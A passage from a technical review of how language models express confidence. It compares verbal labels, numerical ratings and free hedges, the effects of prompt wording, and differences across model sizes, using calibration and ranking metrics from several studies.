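|---|---|---|---|
| Plain label | A list of phrases | Ada Lovelace died in Paris: likely | A survey of people, or accuracy on checked answers |
| Label with a range | A list of phrases, each with a range of probabilities | Ada Lovelace died in Paris: likely (defined as 0.6–0.7) | The middle of the range |
| Free hedge | At most a request to express doubt | She probably died in Paris in 1852. | A judge model that reads the sentence |

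*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical list of labels with ranges. It has ten entries, from "Almost no chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0), and the model replies with the name alone. This is in effect a ten-point numerical scale with named points. The six phrases in Jiang and colleagues' separate-call prompt work in much the same way, since each came with a percentage. With plain labels, the prompt doesn't define the words, so the model has to interpret them itself.

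With free hedging, the model gives no separate ratings. It chooses which statements to hedge, and the reader has to work out what each hedge covers, as with a single rating for a sentence that makes two claims. A sentence without a hedge is also ambiguous, because models often state things flatly even on subjects where they are unreliable.

Most research has used numbers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 publications since 2022 and found that 61% of the methods used numbers and only 19% worked hedges naturally into the text.

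### Turning words into numbers

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) converted the same labels to probabilities in two ways. The first used a social media survey in which 123 people said what probability each phrase suggested. The second used how often the model was right. If 60% of the answers it called "likely" on a set of checked questions were correct, "likely" counted as 0.6. They fitted these values on four fifths of the questions and tested them on the rest. For phrases the model rarely used, they kept the survey value.

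A word's survey value estimates what a reader will take it to mean, while its fitted value is how often the model is right when it uses the word. A low ECE with fitted values is therefore useful to a program that has the fitted table, but it doesn't help a reader who sees only the word.

Suppose that a model puts labels on 100 claims, 67 of them true. The survey values here are made up.

| Label | Claims | True claims | Survey value | Fitted value |
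|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 50 | 45 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Likely | 30 | 18 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Unlikely | 20 | 4 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

With the survey values, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.08. With the fitted values, it is 0, at least on the claims used for fitting. The AUROC is 0.81 with either set of values, because neither conversion changes the order of the labels. Of the 2,211 pairs of a true and a false claim, the true claim has the higher label in 1,548 and the same label in 505.

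AUROC does change if the conversion merges labels or reverses their order. Giving both "almost certain" and "likely" the value 0.79 would keep the ECE close to 0, but the AUROC would fall to 0.71. A reversal can happen when few claims have been checked. If a small sample had five "likely" claims, all true, and ten "almost certain" claims, nine of them true, "likely" would get a value of 1 and "almost certain" 0.9. Using those values on the 100 claims above would give an AUROC of 0.61.

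Tian and colleagues' results seem to show some effect of this kind. For GPT-3.5 on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, fitting cut the ECE of the labels from 0.166 to 0.064. But their measure of how well the ratings rank the answers fell from 0.703 to 0.674, and it fell in 13 of their 15 combinations of model and question set. A conversion that kept every label distinct and in the same order should have left this measure almost unchanged.

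Free hedges need a judge model to score them, because writers can combine them in too many ways for a fixed table to cover. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini-2.0-Flash to extract each assertion from an answer and score from 0 to 1 how decisively the answer stated it. The paper compared several judges and prompts with human ratings of the same hedges. On 300 short answers with added hedges, the best combination had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the human ratings, compared with 0.06 for a scoring set-up from earlier work. On 800 texts of various lengths, the best combination reached 0.66. Poor scoring can therefore badly distort the results of a study of free hedging. The judge can also give the same phrase different scores in different sentences, so converting hedges to numbers this way can raise or lower the AUROC.

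### Labels against numbers on single answers

All the direct comparisons of phrases and numbers in this section use questions with a single answer, either a few words or a choice from a list. The results may not carry over to rating 25 claims from one biography.

Tian and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama-2-70B. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and SciQ, and 817 from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Each model gave its answer and its confidence in one reply, as either a probability or a phrase from a list. The table shows the ECE averaged over the five models.

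| Rating | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number as written | 0.057 | 0.220 | 0.382 |
| Phrase with survey value | 0.086 | 0.175 | 0.349 |
| Number rescaled on checked answers | 0.062 | 0.076 | 0.167 |
| Phrase with fitted value | 0.065 | 0.050 | 0.098 |

Before any adjustment using checked answers, words and numbers were about equally well calibrated. The phrases had the lower ECE in eight of the 15 combinations of model and question set (all three for GPT-3.5, none for Claude 2). Adjusting with checked answers brought the large improvements, for numbers as well as words. The fitted phrases still did somewhat better than the rescaled numbers, but that comparison favours the phrases, because rescaling adjusted a single parameter using a fifth of the data, while fitting set a separate value for each common phrase using most of it.

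Numbers ranked the answers better than words did in 11 of the 15 combinations. The ranking is measured by the area under a curve that plots accuracy against the share of questions answered, as one drops the answers with the lowest confidence. Unlike AUROC, this area also rises when more of the answers are right. Tian and colleagues conclude that models express uncertainty in numbers as well as or better than in words, which is fair for these five models, all now old.

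Yoon and colleagues compared all three kinds of separate rating: a label with a range, a label alone and a bare probability such as 0.95. They tested open models of about 32 billion parameters, including reasoning models, which work through a long chain of thought before they answer. The test used 1,000 questions from each of two factual question sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA. The averages below cover seven models and both question sets. The paper prints the same results for Qwen3 in its thinking mode as for another model, QwQ. This looks like a copying error, so the averages leave out Qwen3 in that mode.

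| Rating | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label with a range | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Label alone | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| Bare probability | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.75 |

Bare probabilities had a higher ECE than labels with ranges in 12 of the 14 cases, which supports the paper's claim that they made calibration worse. But they also had a higher AUROC in ten of the 14. Both effects were clearest in the three reasoning models. With bare probabilities, each was worse calibrated on both question sets but better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

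Part of the calibration gap may be an artefact of the scale. The top label seems to count as 0.95, the middle of its range, whereas a model can write a bare probability of 1. An overconfident model that always gave the highest rating would have an ECE 0.05 lower with labels, despite being just as overconfident. The average gap in the table is only slightly larger, at about 0.06. But some gaps are much too large to explain this way. On NonambigQA, the ECE of R1-Distill-Qwen, a reasoning model, was 0.195 with labels and 0.380 with probabilities.

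Bare probabilities have a higher AUROC, possibly because a decimal allows more distinct values than ten labels do. Answers with the same label can't be ranked against each other, and models don't use all ten labels. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct put more than 80% of its answers in the top two.

Telling the model what range each label covers made little difference on average. The four models that don't reason at length were all slightly better calibrated without the ranges, on both question sets. The reasoning models were better calibrated with the ranges in five of six cases. Most of these differences in ECE are under 0.04, and ECE varied by 0.01 to 0.02 between random resamples of the questions, so only the overall pattern is very informative.

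In both of these studies, the model wrote a new answer for each format. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) avoided this by collecting a label and a number for the same answers in separate calls. Each label had a range, and the numbers ran from 0 to 100. Four models answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first. These were short factual questions from SimpleQA, converted to four options, and science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro.

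| Questions | Model | ECE, label | ECE, number | AUROC, label | AUROC, number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Gemma 3 27B | 0.246 | 0.276 | 0.560 | 0.555 |
| SimpleQA | Gemma 4 31B | 0.351 | 0.421 | 0.533 | 0.507 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | 0.244 | 0.217 | 0.587 | 0.606 |
| SimpleQA | Qwen3 235B | 0.268 | 0.176 | 0.557 | 0.629 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 3 27B | 0.087 | 0.318 | 0.597 | 0.507 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 4 31B | 0.316 | 0.418 | 0.637 | 0.502 |
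| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.408 | 0.504 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3 235B | 0.311 | 0.347 | 0.645 | 0.675 |

Labels were better calibrated than numbers in six of the eight cases and ranked the answers better in five, though both formats ranked them poorly. The format that ranked answers better depended on the model. On both datasets, Qwen3 had a higher AUROC with numbers, while both Gemma models had a higher AUROC with labels. GPT-4o's AUROC was slightly higher with numbers on SimpleQA and clearly higher with labels on MMLU-Pro.

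The Gemma results on MMLU-Pro need some caution. Out of 500 questions, Gemma 3 gave a usable label for all 500 but a usable number for only 307. Gemma 4 gave 391 usable labels and 296 usable numbers, and 292 of those numbers were 100. When almost every rating is the same, the AUROC will be near 0.5. This favors labels for Gemma 4, but a different prompt might have produced more varied numbers.

The two prompts also describe their scales differently. The number prompt defines 100 as "totally certain" and gives 70 as an example of moderate confidence, whereas the highest label in the word prompt is "Almost certain". A model that follows both descriptions could reasonably give different ratings to the same answer.

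A model's labels and numbers for the same answers differed a lot. On SimpleQA, their rank correlation was only 0.36 to 0.51. On MMLU-Pro, it was 0.46 for Qwen3, 0.39 for GPT-4o and 0.03 for Gemma 3. If both formats reflected one underlying estimate, with some rounding in the labels, the correlations should be much higher. So choosing words over numbers can change which answers a model flags as doubtful, as well as how confident it sounds.

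For a long answer, a small trial with the model in question is more useful than a general preference for words or numbers. Labels seem to reduce the harm when a model would otherwise rate nearly every claim 100. But if a model labels 20 of 25 claims in a biography "Almost certain", the labels can't help a reader choose among those 20. Numbers could, if they vary and the variation is informative. Jiang and colleagues' study of long answers doesn't show whether words or numbers work better, because its prompts also differed in other ways.

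### Hedging freely in prose

Hedges in a model's own words are harder to score, and they can change with parts of the prompt that have nothing to do with the facts. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, 250 TriviaQA questions and varied the social situation in the prompt. The model's roles included an employee trying to impress a boss, a suspect under interrogation, and a citizen speaking to a monarch. In a neutral setting, most models expressed confidence in only one form (words or numbers) or not at all. When the prompt described a strict hierarchy, they almost always expressed some uncertainty, often in both forms. This study also tested single answers.

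The study scored numbers by their ECE. For words, it sorted expressions into strengtheners, such as "certainly", and weakeners, such as "might", and used a measure called Yule's Y:

$$Y=\frac{\sqrt{ad}-\sqrt{bc}}{\sqrt{ad}+\sqrt{bc}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers with a strengthener, and $c$ and $d$ are the corresponding numbers with a weakener. If a model is right in 90 of 100 answers with a strengthener and 50 of 100 with a weakener, $Y$ is 0.5. $Y$ is 1 if the model only strengthens right answers and only weakens wrong ones, and −1 if it does the reverse.

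Both measures varied widely between social situations, although the questions were the same. Calibration errors for numbers reached 44%, and the use of strengtheners and weakeners ranged from perfect to completely reversed. The same models' results also varied greatly between subjects on MMLU, an exam-style test, with 100 questions per subject.

The extreme values of $Y$ mean less than they seem to. The measure ignores every answer without a strengthener or a weakener, and it equals 1 whenever $b$ or $c$ is zero and $a$ and $d$ are not. A model that strengthened 50 right answers and no wrong ones, and weakened 40 right answers and one wrong one, would score 1, even though nearly all the answers it weakened were right. With 250 questions and few errors, such cases could be common. The ECE doesn't have this weakness, and its variation shows that the setting matters for numbers too.

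In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues tested faithful calibration, which is how well a model's hedges match its own consistency. They tested 16 models on ten datasets, with answers of up to 250 tokens, and compared how decisive each assertion sounded with how well 20 further answers supported it. Most of the datasets ask for a single answer, so the responses are more like short explanations than biographies.

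When not asked to express uncertainty, the models sounded almost fully decisive even when their other answers disagreed. Their faithfulness scores averaged 0.36 to 0.54 over the ten datasets. The researchers then tried four short requests for uncertainty and kept the best-scoring prompt for each model and dataset, which raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. Because they chose the prompts after seeing the scores, the improvement looks somewhat larger than a user could expect. Which of the four requests they used made little difference overall, and the best one differed between models.

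These scores are low, since a model can get about 0.75 on one-sentence answers by always sounding half certain. More elaborate requests, such as worked examples with reasoning, raised any model's average on three sets of factual questions by at most 0.08. The paper's own reflective system prompt did better, improving faithfulness by up to 61%. People preferred its answers to those from a simple request for uncertainty 83% of the time, but this preference doesn't show that the hedges were in the right places.

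The results also depend on how the study measures consistency. An extra answer that doesn't mention an assertion counts as half a vote in favour. Eight of 20 biographies gave the date of Lovelace's notes and 12 left it out, so the date would score 0.70. Under the two earlier rules for sampling agreement, it would score 0.40 or 1. A plain statement of the date would therefore look a little too decisive at 0.70, far too decisive at 0.40 and exactly right at 1. The study also drew its extra answers with beam search, which looks for the most probable texts and tends to return near-duplicates. That probably makes the models look more consistent than they would with ordinary sampling.

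In the most relevant work on long answers, *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band and colleagues (2024) trained a model to include confidence statements in its prose, either as percentages or as phrases like "I am certain that". They judged a passage by whether someone who had read it gave calibrated probabilities for the possible answers to a related question. After a passage about Lovelace, for example, the question might be where she died. The reader converts the phrases into probabilities, so this method doesn't need a table of what each phrase means, but the result depends on the reader as well as the text. During training, another language model took the reader's place. The study is evidence of what training can achieve, since a prompt alone wouldn't give the model any feedback from readers.

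The UNCLE benchmark (2025) pairs questions that need a long answer with short questions about the same facts. If a model can't answer "Where did Ada Lovelace die?" correctly, it should hedge the place of death when it writes her biography. Researchers can therefore check whether the model hedges the facts it doesn't know and leaves the ones it does know unhedged. On this benchmark, current models failed to convey uncertainty properly in long answers, and training helped more than prompting. However, a short question is an imperfect test of what the model knew while writing, because the surrounding text can make a fact easier or harder to recall.

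### What readers take the words to mean

Even well-chosen words can mislead if readers interpret them differently. In research that Ulmer and colleagues review, people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. A single survey value for the word doesn't show this spread. If a model writes that Lovelace "possibly" died in Paris, one reader may treat the claim as almost settled while another dismisses it.

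How people interpret a phrase also depends on the subject. They read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event is more common or its consequences are more serious. For example, "possible" suggested a greater likelihood for deafness than for insomnia, although the two conditions in the study were equally prevalent. A fixed scale of phrases could therefore mean one thing in a biography and another in medical advice, even if the model used it consistently.

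People tend to prefer words when they express their own uncertainty and numbers when they hear about someone else's. In fields such as medicine and intelligence analysis, where misunderstandings can have serious consequences, speakers often prefer numbers too. This suggests that readers of a long answer may want percentages even if hedged prose looks more natural.

Percentages also have problems. People usually take round numbers as approximate and other numbers as precise, so a rating of 52% can suggest a careful calculation that never took place. Readers who are less comfortable with numbers may misread them. People also find "It is 60% certain" more trustworthy and "I am 60% certain" more agreeable and engaging, so a model's developer could make a rating seem more reliable just by rephrasing it.

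Nearly all of this research concerns people talking to people. Individual speakers tend to use confidence words consistently, so a listener can learn what a colleague means by "probably". That is harder with a model whose hedges change with the role it is playing. Showing the range beside the label, as in "likely (60–70%)", would remove some of the ambiguity for the reader. But the range is only the prompt's definition of the label. If only half of the claims labelled "likely" turn out to be true, the range gives the reader a precise but wrong figure, and it would be more useful to show the percentage that proved true when checked.

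## How much does the wording of the request change the ratings?

Two prompts can both ask how likely a claim is to be true but differ in the range of numbers, what the end points mean and what the model has to write first. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* by Xiong, Hu and colleagues and *On Verbalized Confidence Scores* by Yang, Tsai and Yamada, both from 2024, were early, broad evaluations of such differences. According to Meyer and colleagues, they found that prompts had large effects, that models were systematically overconfident and that no single way of asking was best.

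Newer studies give more detail on which wording changes matter, but nearly all of them use questions with one short answer. The only clean test of wording on claims from long answers in this report is in *Atomic Calibration*, where naming the topic usually improved discrimination.

### The same answers, rated three ways

Meyer and colleagues kept 99 questions in their trivia test. For the ratings given with the answers, DeepSeek Flash had an AUROC of 0.956 and an ECE of 0.029, and Claude Sonnet 5 had an AUROC of 0.937 and an ECE of 0.048. The researchers also reworded the second request, which asked for P(True) as a written number, in two ways while keeping the answers fixed. One asked for the probability that the answer was correct, from 0 to 100. The other asked for the probability that it was incorrect, which they subtracted from 1.

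The table compares each rewording with the original P(True) request.

| Model | Rewording | Average change in rating | Ratings that changed by 0.2 or more | Ratings that crossed 0.8 | AUROC, original → reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Chance of being right, 0–100 | 0.084 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0.920 → 0.944 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Chance of being wrong | 0.043 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 0.920 → not reported |
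| Claude Sonnet 5 | Chance of being right, 0–100 | 0.053 | 6.1% | 4.0% | 0.959 → 0.927 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Chance of being wrong | 0.066 | 7.1% | 6.1% | 0.959 → 0.909 |

If a program showed answers rated at least 0.8 and sent the rest to a person for checking, changing only the wording of the request would move four to nine of the 99 answers from one group to the other.

The effect on discrimination is much less certain. DeepSeek made only nine errors and Claude eight, so changes in AUROC of 0.02 to 0.05 could easily be chance. Claude's AUROC would fall from 0.959 to 0.909 if one wrong answer moved up the ranking past 36 of the 91 right ones. The paper gives no margins of error for the rewordings, but it does for another comparison on the same data. Averaging DeepSeek's ratings with its agreement over three more answers raised AUROC by 0.017, with a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.09.

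Some of the change in ratings may come from randomness in the models' output rather than from the wording. The paper doesn't report how much the ratings vary when a model gets the identical request twice. Claude ran at its provider's default temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is), so its ratings might have varied even if the wording had stayed the same. Randomness is a weaker explanation for DeepSeek, because its P(True) call used a temperature of 0.

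The averages also don't show whether many ratings moved a little or a few moved a lot. A reversed question is easy to misread, and if a model overlooks the word "incorrect" and writes 0.95, the conversion turns this into 0.05. Four such misreadings would account for most of DeepSeek's average change of 0.043, and exactly four of its ratings moved by 0.2 or more.

The paper reports no calibration figures for the two rewordings, but its results for the first two requests show how far calibration can move. DeepSeek's P(True) averaged 0.776, although 90.9% of its answers were right. The ECE was 0.133, equal to the gap between those two figures, so the average rating was not above the accuracy in any group. The ratings DeepSeek gave with its answers had an ECE of 0.029, so they must have averaged at least 0.88. DeepSeek therefore rated the same answers at least 0.10 lower on average in the second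 call, though the timing had changed as well as the question. For Claude, the second request gave a worse ECE (0.075) but a better AUROC.

### Changing the scale or the key word

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tried seven wordings of the confidence request. Three asked for the probability that the answer was correct, on a scale of 0–1, 0–100% or 0–10. Two replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty". The last two offered 13 phrases, as a plain list or as lettered options, and the researchers converted the phrases to numbers. The study covers 11 models with up to 123 billion parameters and short questions from four sets.

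They measure robustness to wording as

$$R=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{sd}_i$$

where $\text{sd}_i$ is the standard deviation of the ratings that the answer to question $i$ gets under the different prompts. A score of 1 means that the wording makes no difference. Over the seven wordings, the average was 0.913, so the ratings of one answer typically had a standard deviation of about 0.09.

Part of this comes from the conversion, because the highest phrase counts as only 0.95. A model that always chose the top of the scale would still have a standard deviation of 0.02. The paper also prints the "certainty" prompt with a range of 0 to 10 but describes the range as 0 to 1, which leaves some doubt about how the researchers converted those replies.

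Numerical ratings correlated better with each other than with ratings given as phrases, even when the scale or key word changed. Larger models were more consistent across wordings than models with up to 32 billion parameters, which had particular trouble with the lettered phrases. The choice of numerical range therefore seems to matter less than the choice between numbers and words. But the paper doesn't report ECE or AUROC separately for each wording, so it's unclear which range works best.

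Rewording the earlier request for the answer had much less effect. With ten versions, such as "Answer the question with minimal words", average robustness was 0.986, counting only the versions that led to equivalent answers. In one dramatic exception, which the researchers picked as an illustration, Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model gave equivalent answers to all ten versions of a question about the element with the symbol Ti, but rated its answer 1 five times and 0 five times. The high average means that such swings are rare.

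High robustness doesn't show that the ratings are good, because a model that rates everything 0.95 would be perfectly robust. Xia and colleagues therefore add two measures based on ten sampled answers to the same question. Stability is defined like robustness, but for differently worded answers with the same meaning. Sensitivity compares the average difference in rating between the most common answer and the rarest with the average difference among versions of the most common answer. If the first difference is much larger, the rating depends on the answer's meaning.

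Stated ratings scored 0.98 to 1.00 on stability but only 0.03 to 0.08 on sensitivity, depending on the question set. P(True), which is read from token probabilities, scored 0.18 to 0.28 on sensitivity. If asked where Ada Lovelace died, a model whose stated ratings had such low sensitivity would rate "Paris" almost the same as "London". This is consistent with how poorly the stated ratings discriminated, with an average AUROC of 0.60 to 0.66.

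### End points and examples

The prompts in this report define a rating of 0 in different ways, including "likely incorrect", "no confidence" and "very obscure". None of the studies changed only this definition, so its separate effect on calibration and discrimination is unknown.

The anchor that reserves 0 for obscure facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, is the most suspect. Jiang and colleagues included it in the one-pass prompt they used on claims from long answers and got poor results, though other features of that prompt may have caused them.

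Such an anchor could mislead. "Ada Lovelace was born on 10 December 1815" is true and "Ada Lovelace was born on 12 December 1815" is false, but a model that rates difficulty will give both claims the same number because the two dates are equally hard to know.

Difficulty can still be informative when some claims are harder than others. Xia and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions, each with a random difficulty $d$ between 0 and 1, and ten answers to each question, each right with probability $1-d$. A method that rated every answer $1-d$ had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, but a sensitivity of 0. An anchor that adds information about difficulty could therefore do well in a test that mixes easy and hard facts, yet be useless for choosing between two dates of birth for the same person.

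The simulated method uses the exact difficulty of each question, which no model has. The anchor doesn't seem to have brought even this benefit in Jiang and colleagues' data, since most of the AUROCs were close to 0.5. Perhaps obscurity and falsehood are only weakly correlated in biographies, where an exact date can be right and a broad statement about a career wrong. A safer anchor would reserve 0 for certainly false claims and 1 for certainly true ones, though it also needs testing.

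Examples in the prompt can cause the same confusion. Giving "the earth is round" as an example of a 1 illustrates an obvious fact, which isn't the same as a fact the model has good reason to believe. An example with a number, such as 70 for moderate confidence, may also lead the model to repeat that number. The only direct result on examples comes from Kadavath and colleagues. They found that examples mainly helped calibration, but they used token probabilities and mostly short answers.

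### Asking for reasons or alternatives first

These studies don't isolate the effect of having the model write its reasons before the number, though doing so seems sensible. Wang and Zhang ask for reasoning in all the rating prompts they compare, and Goren and colleagues always ask for reasons when they rate the claims in a long answer.

The nearest comparison to asking for reasons is between reasoning models and ordinary ones. Xia and colleagues found that the stated ratings of reasoning models had a higher AUROC on all four question sets (0.63 to 0.71, against 0.59 to 0.65), but so was their calibration error (ECE). The reasoning models had only 8 and 14 billion parameters, while several of the others were much larger, so the comparison is weak evidence of what asking for reasons would do.

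There is better evidence for asking about alternative answers. Wang and Zhang compared three prompts on 500 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA, HotpotQA (which requires combining several facts) and CoQA (questions asked during a conversation). The first prompt asks for one answer and its rating, the second for two candidate answers, each with a rating, and the third for several candidates plus "None of the above", with ratings that add up to 1. For the last two prompts, the candidate with the highest rating counts as the answer.

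The figures below are averages over the three question sets.

| Model | ECE, one answer | ECE, two candidates | ECE, ratings sum to 1 | AUROC, one answer | AUROC, two candidates | AUROC, ratings sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
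| GPT-5-mini | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Asking for alternatives improved discrimination for all four models. The models produced new answers for each prompt, but the share of right answers hardly changed (about 69% to 70% on average), so differences in the answers probably don't fully explain the improvement.

Calibration improved for three models and got worse for GPT-5-mini, which was already well calibrated. Sharing a total of 1 among several candidates lowers each rating, which helps an overconfident model but can make the ratings too low. On CoQA, GPT-5-mini was right 94% of the time with the third prompt and had an ECE of 0.10. Because ratings can't exceed 1, overconfidence could account for at most about 0.06 of that error, so the rest must come from ratings that were too low.

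Alternatives can also help after the model has rated its answer. DiNCo, another method in Wang and Zhang's comparison, adds up the ratings of an answer and its rivals and, if the total is more than 1, divides the answer's rating by it. Suppose a model rates "Lovelace died in Paris" 0.8 and "Lovelace died in London" 0.7. At most one can be true, but the ratings add up to 1.5, so the first becomes 0.8/1.5, or about 0.53. The full method gives less weight to rivals that overlap with each other or don't clearly contradict the answer, then averages the result with sampling agreement. Among the more complex methods, it was one of the two best on short answers.

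Neither approach has been tested here on claims from long answers, and both would work poorly for some claims. The place of Lovelace's death has obvious alternatives, but it is hard to think of one for "The notes describe a way of computing Bernoulli numbers", other than its denial. Adding two alternatives to each of 25 claims would also make the model write about 50 more claims.

### Warning against overconfidence

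A warning that lowered all the ratings equally would leave the AUROC unchanged, and would improve the ECE only if the ratings had been too high. DeepSeek Flash's P(True) ratings were 0.13 too low on average, so a warning would probably have worsened their ECE. To improve the AUROC, a warning would have to lower the ratings of false claims more than those of true ones.

None of these studies tests such a warning by itself. The closest is SteerConf, a method that Wang and Zhang include in their comparison. It asks the same question several times, with prompts that steer the model towards different levels of confidence, and combines the replies:

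$$C=\mu\cdot\frac{1}{1+\sigma/\mu}\cdot a$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean rating, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the ratings, and $a$ is the share of replies that give the most common answer. If five prompts produce the same answer with ratings of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, the score is 0.72. If all five ratings are 0.8, the score is 0.80.

SteerConf treats a rating that changes when the prompt pushes against it as a sign of doubt. On short answers it did about as well as DiNCo, but that result can't be credited to a warning, because part of the score comes from agreement between repeated answers, which is informative even without steering.

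### Round numbers and ties

Models may use only a few of the 101 ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. Xia and colleagues print 30 stated ratings from three models for five example questions. Twelve are 0.95, nine are 1, eight are 0 and one is 0.85. These are illustrations, not a random sample, but they fit Kumaran's results, where Gemma 4 rated nearly every answer 100. These studies don't measure how strongly ratings bunch in long answers or whether a finer scale helps.

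A made-up example shows the effect on thresholds. Suppose that a model rates 100 claims, 20 of them false, and uses only four numbers.

| Rating | Claims | False claims | Claims kept with this cut-off | Share of kept claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 6 | 60 | 10% |
| 0.90 | 25 | 6 | 85 | 14% |
| 0.80 | 10 | 5 | 95 | 18% |
| 0.60 | 5 | 3 | 100 | 20% |

A user who accepts at most 12% false claims has to discard 40 claims, and one who accepts at most 5% can't keep any. Every cut-off from 0.91 to 0.95 keeps the same claims. A user with time to check 30 claims would start with the 15 rated lowest, then have to choose the other 15 at random from the 25 rated 0.90.

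Bunching also makes the effect of a new wording hard to predict. If a reworded request led the model to write 0.94 wherever it had written 0.95, the order of the claims and the AUROC would stay the same. But a program with a cut-off of 0.95 would go from keeping 60 claims to keeping none, while one with a cut-off of 0.85 would behave as before. In Meyer and colleagues' test, 4% to 9% of ratings crossed the cut-off of 0.8, but the share could be much higher or lower at 0.9.

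In the example, 29% of the pairs of a true and a false claim have tied ratings, and the AUROC is 0.72. Breaking every tie correctly would raise it to 0.87, while breaking them at random would leave it at 0.72 on average. Asking for two decimal places therefore helps only if the extra digits help distinguish true claims from false ones.

Jiang and colleagues tested one way to break ties between claims in long answers. They averaged sampling agreement over five answers, which also produces many ties, with the rating from the six-phrase prompt. On biographies, this raised the AUROC from 0.835 to 0.870 for GPT-3.5, from 0.812 to 0.827 for GPT-4 and from 0.801 to 0.817 for Llama-3-70B. On Natural Questions, where the phrases did badly and the labels were less reliable, it lowered GPT-4's AUROC from 0.731 to 0.596.

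However, averaging can rank a claim with a confident phrase above one that more answers support, because one step on the phrase scale is worth 20 percentage points, as much as support from one more answer. Dividing the phrase rating by 100 before adding it would limit it to breaking ties between claims with equal agreement, so a bad set of ratings could do much less damage.

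## How much do the ratings differ between models and subjects?

A prompt that works for one model may not work for another. For example, Llama's and Gemma's tags had opposite calibration results. Larger models usually state a confidence closer to their accuracy, but they aren't always much better at identifying which of their claims are false.

### Model size

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* has the most detailed comparison of model sizes on long answers. Seven open models from 2023 and 2024 rated claims from their own finished answers on a scale of 0 to 10.

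| Model | ECE, biographies | AUROC, biographies | ECE, LongFact | AUROC, LongFact | ECE, WildHallucinations | AUROC, WildHallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 26.8% | 0.711 | 3.5% | 0.669 | 5.3% | 0.798 |
| Llama-3-70B | 10.6% | 0.732 | 4.2% | 0.742 | 4.3% | 0.812 |
| Mistral-7B | 44.5% | 0.650 | 10.0% | 0.679 | 19.7% | 0.681 |
| Mistral-8x7B | 15.3% | 0.708 | 5.3% | 0.726 | 7.6% | 0.729 |
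| Qwen2-7B | 41.5% | 0.642 | 3.5% | 0.626 | 8.2% | 0.704 |
| Qwen2-57B | 23.2% | 0.693 | 2.2% | 0.713 | 5.2% | 0.772 |
| Qwen2-72B | 11.4% | 0.716 | 6.1% | 0.771 | 4.0% | 0.792 |

On biographies, the largest model in each family had less than half the calibration error of the smallest. AUROC improved much less, from 0.711 to 0.732 for Llama and from 0.642 to 0.716 for Qwen2. For Llama, this means that if you take 100 pairs of a true and a false claim, the largest model rated the true claim higher in only about two more pairs than the smallest did.

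A model can become better calibrated just by making fewer false claims. Suppose a small and a large model both give a rating of 0.95 to 80% of their true claims and 60% of their false claims, and 0.75 to the rest. If half of the small model's claims are true and 80% of the large model's are, the ECE is 0.39 for the small model and 0.10 for the large one. Both have an AUROC of 0.60, because the large model is no better at telling its true claims from its false ones.

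Judging by the Brier scores, better calibration seems to account for most of the improvement on biographies. If the gap between rating and truth is about the same at every rating, the reliability error in Murphy's decomposition is roughly the square of the ECE. By this estimate, the reliability error fell by 0.159 between the smallest and largest Qwen2 models, while the Brier score fell by 0.187. For Llama, the two fell by 0.061 and 0.097, respectively.

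The larger models may also have a harder task. Each model rates its own claims, and a larger model probably makes fewer obvious mistakes, so its false claims are harder to spot. Having smaller and larger models rate the same claims would separate this effect from their ability to rate.

The pattern was different on LongFact, where AUROC rose by 0.07 for Llama and 0.15 for Qwen2, but ECE got slightly worse for both. The small models' ECE was already low there.

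On short questions too, lower calibration error does not always come with much better discrimination. In 2023, *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* found that GPT-4 had a lower ECE than older models but an average AUROC of only 0.627. On TriviaQA, Wang and Zhang reported an ECE of 0.48 for Qwen3-4B and 0.05 for GPT-5-mini, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.79. Qwen3-4B answered 48% of the questions correctly and GPT-5-mini 89%, a difference almost as large as the one in ECE.

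Rescaling a model's scores can have a similar effect. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) rescaled Llama-3.1-8B's token-probability scores on TruthfulQA. The ECE fell from 0.386 to 0.154, while the AUROC stayed at 0.794.

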